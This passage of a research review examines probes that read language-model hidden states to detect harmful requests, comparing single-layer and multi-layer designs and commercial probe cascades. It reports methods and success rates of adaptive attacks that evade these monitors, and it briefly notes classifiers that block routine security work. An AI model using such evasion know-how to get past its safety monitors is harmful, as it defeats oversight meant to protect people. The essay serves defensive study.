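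The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't justify relying on a single-layer detector. The text of the prompt also determines everything the model will compute, so by the same reasoning a detector could ignore hidden states and read only the text. The difficulty is in computing a correct judgment from the information.

Nikolaou and colleagues recover prompts from the hidden states of all the tokens at one layer. Their method goes through the positions in order, trying possible tokens in the model at each one until a token reproduces the recorded hidden state. This takes many runs of the model's layers and yields only the original text, which the detector still has to classify. The researchers leave efficient recovery from the last token's hidden state alone to future work.

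*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives this distinction a formal basis. It defines a measure that counts only the information an observer with limited computing power can use. Ordinary information about a prompt cannot increase as the layers process it, but usable information can, because the layers may convert information into a form the observer can read.

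A small example shows how. Suppose a request is harmful when two numbers in the hidden state have the same sign and harmless when their signs differ:

| First number | Second number | Harmful? | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | Yes | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | No | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | No | −1 |

The two numbers fully determine the class of each case, but no linear probe on them can classify all four cases correctly. A probe based on the difference between group averages fails entirely, because both groups average (0, 0). If the next layer writes their product into the hidden state, a linear probe at that layer can classify every case correctly. The household instructions in *When Words Are Safe but Actions Kill* have a similar structure, since the danger depends on the combination of object and place.

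The same thing happens in trained networks. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* notes that later layers of an image classifier contain no new information about the image, but in its experiments linear probes predicted the label better from deeper layers.

### What a better detector would need

A single layer contains enough information to detect harmful processing if the detector reads every token. The weakness is therefore in a simple readout such as a linear probe, and a more capable detector at the same layer could in principle catch what the probe misses.

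Such a detector would need a sensible way to combine information from different tokens, since taking the highest probe score across the prompt caused far too many false alarms in Doda's experiments. It would also need to compute more than a weighted sum. If only the later layers make the harmful meaning easy to read, a detector at an early layer has to do equivalent work itself, which in the worst case could take about as much computation as running those layers.

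In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared detectors built into a model with separate classifiers of various sizes. Linear probes on intermediate layers performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size. When they retrained the model's final layer as a detector, it outperformed a classifier a quarter of the model's size. The richer readout may have helped, since a whole layer can draw on all the tokens and compute nonlinear functions of them. But the retrained layer also came later in the model than the probed layers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the readout.

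A richer readout will not help if the training data lack the relevant examples, and there may also be a theoretical limit. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows that language models could exist for which no efficient prompt filter works, because attackers could easily construct harmful prompts that any such filter would be unable to tell from harmless ones. The paper doesn't show that current models are of this kind. Its result is also about filters outside the model, so it does not rule out detection by a probe, which reads the model's internals. But a probe on an early layer partly resembles an outside filter, because later layers can do computation that the probe cannot.

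### Two probes under attack

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested single-layer probes against an attacker who knows about them. They placed linear probes at layers 8 and 16 of Vicuna-7B-v1.5, a 32-layer chat model with weak safety training, and set each probe's threshold to flag about 1% of a set of ordinary instructions.

The researchers used an automated search to reword 100 harmful requests so that they would get past a probe and still get the model to answer. The attack was adaptive, since they ran it separately against each probe and it could check whether that probe would block a candidate prompt. They repeated the search three times.

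| Measure | Layer 16 probe | Layer 8 probe |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, harmful against harmless prompts | 0.933 | 0.643 |
| AUROC, one harmless collection against another | 0.792 | 0.866 |
| Plain harmful prompts blocked | 89 of 100 | 21 of 100 |
| Adaptively attacked prompts blocked | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Harmless prompts from the same benchmark blocked | 26% | 7% |

The layer 16 probe detects plainly worded harmful prompts fairly well, although its 89% detection rate comes with many false alarms on similar harmless prompts. The layer 8 probe separates two collections of harmless prompts better than it separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, so it mostly detects topic or source.

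Whenever the search found a prompt that the probe would let through, it chose that prompt, so a zero means that it found one for every request in all three runs. It doesn't mean that the probe would miss every jailbreak. But the margin was substantial. At layer 16, attacked prompts scored 66.4 points lower on average than the plain versions, and the highest score among them was −10.5, against a threshold of −5.2.

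These prompts also drew harmful answers from the model, in 73% of attempts with the layer 16 probe in place and 74% with no defence. The harmful requests evidently reached the later layers in a usable form while the probe's score was low, as the argument predicts. The experiment doesn't show which part of the hidden state carried the requests, or whether a differently trained probe at layer 16 would have caught them.

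The attack may not have needed to adapt to the probe. Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the layer 16 probe on 700 prompts from searches that had targeted other defences or the undefended model, and it blocked only 30, or about 4%. Wordings that got Vicuna to answer usually lowered the probe's score anyway.

The search still succeeded in 75% of attempts when it had to get past the probes at layers 8 and 16 at once. This is a weak test of multi-layer detection because the layer 8 probe was already poor.

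A separate guard model with 8 billion parameters, which reads the text of the prompt and the reply, did much better. It cut the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%. The comparison somewhat favours the guard model, because running it on every candidate in the search would have taken too much compute. A second kind of automated attack, with a much smaller budget, got past the guard model in 19% of attempts. The layer 16 probe made almost no difference to that attack, which succeeded in 21% of attempts with the probe and 22% without any defence.

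The results were less clear in Llama-2-7b-chat, which has stronger safety training. There the layer 16 probe blocked 48 of 100 attacked prompts, the ones for which the search had found no way past the probe. But the attack on the undefended model had succeeded for only one of those 48 requests, so the model's own refusals would have stopped almost all of them without the probe.

### What the attacker can see

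How much these findings matter to a company depends on who is attacking. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) distinguishes attackers who ignore the detector, those who know how it works but can't access it, and those who can query it. An attacker who has the weights of the model, the probe or both has a further advantage.

The argument applies fully to an attacker who has both the model's weights and the probe, because they can compute any prompt's score in advance. Published attacks have evaded detectors based on hidden states. But an attacker may not be able to evade the probe for every request, because they can't set the hidden state directly, only choose the words of the prompt, and the prompt still has to make the model answer.

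Keeping only the probe secret may not help much. Llorente-Saguer found that two ways of fitting a harm direction to the same 200 prompts gave directions only about 9° apart on average. An attacker with the model's weights could probably estimate a company's probe if it was trained on similar data and reads the same tokens. Anyone who can download a model can also run it without the probe, so this attack matters mainly when a company offers a service built on a public model or when someone steals the weights of a private one.

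Attackers who can only query a commercial service normally see just an answer or a refusal. They may not know whether a probe, another filter or the model itself caused the refusal. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), for example, describes a system in which a linear probe is only the first of two stages. The argument still implies that a probe may have gaps, but it doesn't establish how many attempts it would take to find one.

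Alotaibi and Ahmed's success rates do not apply directly to these attackers. Their main search evaluated a median of 720 candidates per request and used model scores that customers usually cannot see. Hundreds of attempts at one harmful request would also give a company many chances to notice the account. But the 700 prompts that were not aimed at the probe suggest that an attacker may get past a weak probe without learning anything about it.

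**Attackers who don't know that a probe exists** are trying to persuade the model, so they evade the probe only if the wording that persuades the model also happens to lower the probe's score. The argument shows that this is possible, but only tests on realistic jailbreaks can measure how often it happens. Doda's probes caught most harmful requests in ready-made jailbreak templates, while the layer 16 probe in Vicuna missed nearly all of the prompts optimised by a search that didn't use the probe.

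*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* compares Latent Guard, a detector that reads hidden states, with the models' own refusals on reworded prompts. On familiar prompts, detectors based on hidden states were almost perfect, with AUROCs of at least 0.998. On the reworded ones, the models refused a median of 32% of harmful prompts and 4.5% of harmless ones. At the same false-alarm rate, Latent Guard caught 23% of the harmful prompts. It did worse than the model's refusals in 13 models and better in none. Another detector caught about 17 percentage points more than Latent Guard, so some of the shortfall comes from how Latent Guard reads the hidden states.

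## Detectors that read several layers, and what companies use

In January 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind and at Anthropic each described a probe built for a commercial language model. Both groups recommend passing suspicious or uncertain cases to a separate language model. Google's probe reads one layer, halfway through Gemini, while Anthropic's reads every layer of Claude. The probes also differ in subject, training data and the text they read, so comparing them doesn't show how many layers a detector needs, but Anthropic tested the number of layers directly.

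### Google's probe: one layer and many tokens

Kramár and colleagues, whose probe detects requests for help with cyberattacks, did not compare layers, and list the lack of an all-layer probe among the limitations of their work. They concentrated on how to combine the tokens of a prompt into one score. The simplest way is to average a linear probe's score over all $n$ tokens:

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot h_j + b.$$

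Averaging across tokens works badly on long prompts. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, and the researchers made long test prompts by placing harmful requests before, after or among large amounts of code. The averaging probe missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones, because the harmless tokens outweighed the harmful ones.

An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but it can fail in the same way. Suppose a request has 100 harmful tokens, and the probe gives each of them 150 times the weight of a harmless token. If there are also 1,000 harmless tokens, the harmful ones get 94% of the total weight. If there are 900,000, the harmful ones get 1.6%. The attention probe missed 88% of long attacks.

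Taking the highest-scoring token avoids this dilution but causes false alarms, since a longer prompt has more harmless tokens that could score highly by accident. As a compromise, the researchers' preferred probe computes a weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens, then takes the highest result. The table compares these methods with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers prompted to classify the same requests.

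| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Known jailbreaks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention-weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Highest tokens | 0.0% | 44.0% | 0.8% | 3.9% |
| Highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

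All four probes read the same layer, so these large differences come from their training and other parts of their design. Reading more layers might not have helped the averaging probe, because averaging would dilute the signal at every layer. Including long prompts in the training data did help. An attention probe trained that way missed only 1.3% of long attacks, but training cost 22 times as much. The probe with ten-token windows did nearly as well when trained only on short prompts.

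The researchers also tested a cascade, in which a probe decides the easy cases and passes the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which takes more compute to run. The system allows a prompt if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper threshold, and sends it to Flash if the score is in between. The best setting sent about 8% of prompts to Flash, although an appendix gives 3% for the same setting. This setting had a lower measured error than the probe or Flash alone, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

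Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do little to stop adaptive attacks, and they ran only a fairly mild test of such attacks. Another model made one attempt to rewrite each harmful request as a story, and their preferred probe missed 42.5% of the successful rewrites.

In an earlier version, the attacking model had ten turns and learned after each one whether it had got past the detector. It did no better than ten independent first attempts would have, so an attacker could make progress just by trying again, without learning anything about the probe.

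### Anthropic's probe: every layer and the whole exchange

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a detector for requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The detector classifies the prompt together with the reply as the model writes it. Anthropic's previous system used separate classifiers for prompts and replies, and attackers found ways to exploit the separation.

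Some attackers scattered the pieces of a harmful question through a computer program and told the model to reassemble them. Others had the model replace the names of chemicals with innocent words, so that the reply looked harmless to a classifier that couldn't see the prompt. Two attacks that combined fragmented requests with disguised replies lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. But the large difference between the two suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

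For each token $t$, the probe joins the hidden states of all $L$ layers end to end and computes one linear score. This is the same as adding up a score from each layer:

$$z_t = \sum_{l=1}^{L} w_l \cdot h_{l,t} + b.$$

Training adjusts the probe's weights for all the layers together, so the probe can learn to subtract one layer's reading from another's. Averaging the scores of separate probes would not allow this.

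A single odd token could still cause a false alarm, so during training the researchers averaged the scores over the latest 16 tokens:

$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}.$$

If one token scores 8 and the other fifteen each score −2, the average is −1.4 and the exchange looks harmless. If all sixteen tokens score 1, the average is 1, which points towards harm. In use, the probe keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

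The training labels created another problem. Each label applies to a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may begin with an innocent question. Penalising the probe equally at every token would teach it to be suspicious of innocent openings. The researchers therefore weighted the training error at each token by

$$a_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t}}{\sum_{j} e^{\bar{z}_j}}.$$

If the averaged score is −4 in the opening and 3 once the harmful content appears, a token in the later part has about 1,100 times the weight of one in the opening. The probe can then treat the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting concentrates the penalty on the most suspicious token, the one that would have caused a false alarm. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and using both reduced it the most.

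### What the extra layers added

*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares probes that read different numbers of layers in Claude Sonnet 4. The test used about 7,000 exchanges from people paid to attack Anthropic's systems, none of whom had contributed to the training data. Each probe's threshold was set so that it would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe that read all layers, and every probe that read fewer layers did worse. The paper calls the improvement from multiple layers substantial, but gives the results for smaller numbers of layers only in a chart.

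This comparison is good evidence for reading more than one layer, particularly because the false-alarm rate is low enough for practical use. It is also consistent with the smaller gains that Geometry-Lite and HERALD made on public benchmarks. But it covers only one model, one subject and a fixed set of attacks, so it is more relevant to the detection claim than to the security claim.

A probe that reads every layer needs little computation compared with a separate classifier. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, the paper estimates about 377,000 operations per token for an all-layer probe. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

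The extra layers are harder to handle during training. At two bytes per number, one layer's hidden states for a million-token prompt take up about 8 gigabytes, and all 46 layers take up about 377. Kramár and colleagues recommend saving hidden states to disk, which makes it quick to try new one-layer probes. Anthropic's researchers found it faster to run the language model again than to move so much stored data. With an all-layer probe, the model also can't stop processing a harmful prompt partway through.

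### The two-stage system

Anthropic's complete system uses the probe to screen every exchange. If the score passes a threshold, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained as a classifier examines the exchange too. The final score combines the two:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

The researchers tested the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, in a shadow deployment, where a detector's decisions do not affect users. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage for a closer check, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. The probe can therefore be wrong about most of the exchanges it sends on without annoying many users, which makes a cascade much more practical than a probe that blocks exchanges by itself.

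Most of the saving comes from how little computation the probe needs. An earlier cascade used two external classifiers, with the smaller one using about a third as much computation as the larger. If the larger uses 1 unit per exchange and processes 10% of traffic, that system uses an average of $1/3 + 0.10$, or 0.43 units per exchange. With a probe that uses almost no computation at the first stage and 5.5% of traffic reaching the second, the average is about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth as much. The researchers report the same eightfold reduction. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the whole system adds about 1% to computation.

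The researchers also paid people to attack the system for an estimated 1,736 hours. The attackers had to find one strategy that worked on eight questions about weapons. The researchers counted a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attack attempts | Production traffic refused |
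|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two external classifiers in a cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and external classifier in a cascade | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cascade with a probe had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per attempt, and nobody found a single strategy that got detailed enough answers to all eight questions. But the evidence that this new system uses less compute is much stronger than the evidence that it is more secure, because only one vulnerability was found, which is too few for a precise comparison. If the new system were only as secure as the exchange classifier, 198,000 attempts would still produce one vulnerability or none about 48% of the time. If it were only as secure as the oldest system in the table, that would happen about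 12% of the time.

The failure to find a strategy that got the model to answer all eight questions is also limited evidence. The paid attackers didn't find one for the earlier cascade either, but experts working outside the bounty programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. The attackers had access to Claude only through a programming interface, without the model's weights or the probe.

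In a cascade, the second classifier runs only on exchanges that the probe escalates, so an attacker who stays below the escalation threshold evades the whole system, however good the second classifier is. This is harder to do when the probe escalates 5.5% of traffic than when it flags only 0.05%. The full system withstood many hours of attacks by people, but the results don't show how much of that was due to reading every layer.

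### The arithmetic of combining probes

Suppose two probes each miss 20% of harmful prompts, and a system flags a prompt if either probe does. If their errors are independent, both miss only $0.2 \times 0.2$, or 4%. If they miss exactly the same prompts, the system still misses 20% and the extra probe adds nothing. Between these cases, the share that both miss is

$$m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m),$$

where $m$ is the miss rate of each probe and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses.

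| Correlation between misses | Harmful prompts missed by both |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 0.8 | 16.8% |
| 1 | 20% |

Combining probes also raises the false alarm rate. If two probes each flag 3% of harmless prompts independently, the pair flags $1 - 0.97^2$, or 5.9%. To bring the rate back to 3%, the developer would have to tighten each probe's threshold until it flagged about 1.5%, and each would then miss more harmful prompts. If each missed 30%, the pair would miss 9% with independent errors. With strongly correlated misses, the pair could miss nearly 30%, which is worse than using one probe at its original setting.

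A probe trained on all layers together, like Anthropic's, has one score and one threshold, so its false alarms don't add up in this way. But it can't correct an error if no combination of its readings distinguishes the prompt from harmless ones, or if it couldn't have learned the right combination from its training.

Probes at different layers of one model are unlikely to make independent errors. They read largely the same residual stream, often at the same token, and can learn the same shortcuts from the same training prompts. If the model misinterprets a disguised request in its early layers, the later layers build on that error.

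In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security 2026), Liu, He and colleagues measured how similarly a model's layers respond to harmful prompts. They added 16 kinds of phrase, such as a statement that the content was fictional, and recorded how often a probe at each layer still detected the prompts. Probes at neighbouring layers gave very similar results, but those at distant layers could differ considerably. In Qwen3-4B, for example, probes at early layers detected most prompts that began with the claim about fiction, while those at the final layers missed most of them.

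Reading a few well-separated layers should therefore help more than reading several neighbouring ones. But the measurement compares average detection rates, so it doesn't give the correlation needed for the formula. Two layers that each catch 80% of the same group of prompts could miss the same 20% or a different 20%.

An attacker can also make combined probes less effective than they look on ordinary data by repeatedly rewording a request. If each rewording has an independent chance of evasion, the attacker would need five attempts on average to evade one probe with a 20% miss rate, and 25 to evade two such probes with independent errors. The second probe helps, but 25 attempts is not many for an automated search.

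### Combining a probe with a different classifier

Adding a separate language model to a probe may help more than adding another layer, because the separate model processes the text with different weights. Anthropic's researchers ranked attacks by the score each detector gave them and compared the rankings. The probe's ranking correlated less with the small external classifier's than the two external classifiers' rankings did with each other, even though all three detectors were trained on the same kind of data. Combining the probe with the small classifier also worked better than combining the two external classifiers, and used less compute.

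The researchers chose the best weighting for each pair on the test attacks themselves, which may have inflated the results for all the pairs. But equal weighting was close to the best for the probe and the small classifier, so the choice of weighting probably doesn't explain their success. The published comparison supports combining different kinds of detector, but it doesn't include two probes at different layers, so it doesn't directly show that an external classifier adds more than a second probe at another layer would.

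Google's results also suggest that probes and language models make different errors. Compared with the preferred probe, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about half as many attacks rewritten as stories but more than three times as many known jailbreaks. It missed 14% of harmful conversations that developed over several turns, while the probe missed 26%. Combining the two could therefore improve on either detector, if the system can determine which one to trust.

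The external classifier has to be good enough to justify running it, and an attacker can target it too. In the adaptive attacks on Vicuna, a guard model stopped far more attacks than probes at two layers did, but it was also much larger, so its advantage may have come from its greater ability as well as its independence.

### Sentinel and a direct attack on one layer or several

HiddenDetect (Jiang et al., 2025) is an earlier detector that combines information from several layers. It looks for refusal-related directions in the hidden states, so it can miss jailbreaks that suppress the refusal signal.

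Liu, He and colleagues built a detector called Sentinel that does not assume the signal is about refusal. They trained a small neural network at each layer, kept the layers that separated harmful from harmless prompts well, and discarded any whose results were too similar to those of a layer already chosen. This left five to eight layers in most of the models they tested, such as layers 1, 6, 9, 11 and 20 in Llama-3.1-8B. A final classifier reads the hidden states of the chosen layers together.

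The paper reports over 94% accuracy under adversarial attacks, where the accuracy of other methods drops by 32%. It bases this claim partly on tests against an attacker who knew the selected layers, the probes' weights and the thresholds. The detailed results of those tests are much weaker than the 94% figure, which would otherwise be strong evidence for the security claim.

The attacker added a string of characters to a harmful prompt and used the detector's gradients to choose replacements that would lower the detector's score. This worked every time against a one-layer version of Sentinel, after an average of 13 rounds, but in at most 58% of cases against the full version, even with up to 500 rounds. An evasion rate of 58% is inconsistent with 94% accuracy under this attack. The 94% figure may refer to fixed collections of adversarial prompts, since Sentinel's accuracy on one of them,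 SneakyPrompt, was between 93% and 96%.

The comparison still suggests that a detector is harder to evade when it reads several layers instead of one. Liu and colleagues attribute this to conflicts between layers, where a change that lowers the score at an early layer often raises it at a later one. But the experiment may overstate the advantage, because the attack on the full version, as described, tried to lower the scores at all the selected layers at once. Sentinel decides with one combined classifier, so an attacker needs to lower only that classifier's score and can leave the scores at some layers high.

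The published objective also rewards the attacker only for evading the detector, not for getting a harmful answer. Some of the successful evasions of either version may therefore have been useless as jailbreaks.

In a further test, the researchers required the attack to keep the hidden states close to those of the original refused prompt, and the attack always failed. They conclude that the full Sentinel makes such attacks practically infeasible. This doesn't follow, because a real attacker has no reason to accept that requirement, and the attack succeeded 58% of the time without it.

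Sentinel's accuracy on ordinary data may also overstate how well it detects harm. Its harmful training prompts were sexual or otherwise explicit image descriptions, while its harmless ones were cheerful sentences an OpenAI model wrote about home life. The researchers tried to match the two groups in structure, but a classifier could still learn to tell them apart by recognising cheerful domestic scenes.

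Sentinel's results on a mixed collection called Labelled suggest that it did learn something of the kind. With Llama-3.1-8B, it had 84.3% accuracy, 84.9% precision (the share of its alarms that were correct) and a 99.1% detection rate. These figures imply that Sentinel flagged roughly 96% of the harmless texts. They also imply that about 84% of the texts were harmful, so flagging every text would have been about as accurate.

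This undermines part of the comparison with HiddenDetect, which was 73.9% accurate on Labelled, against 84.3% for Sentinel. Sentinel also led by 91.2% to 66.7% on a second collection, but the paper describes that collection as jailbreak prompts. If it contains nothing else, the score is only the share of prompts each detector flagged and does not penalise false alarms. Neither result shows that Sentinel is the better detector at a false-alarm rate a company could accept.

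### What the companies have disclosed since

Anthropic has continued to use probes. *Section 3*, an online summary of the cyber chapter in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that probe classifiers monitor three categories of misuse in that model. Anthropic combined the probes with restricted access for vetted partners. The summary doesn't include the number of layers the probes read.

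Information about newer models is less specific. Anthropic's Transparency Hub says that Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Claude Opus 5, but does not explain how they work. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Anthropic's classifiers also block penetration testing and exploit development, although the company acknowledges that many of the blocked activities are routine for security professionals. Some refusals of legitimate work therefore result from policy, so a more accurate probe would not prevent them.

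A detector also helps only on the traffic it runs on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a disclosure in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic introduced its classifiers for biological weapons in May 2025 but did not run them on those contractor chats until April 2026. Anthropic's researchers had already warned in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that infrastructure bugs can act as effective jailbreaks, and recommended testing the whole deployed system as well as the classifier.
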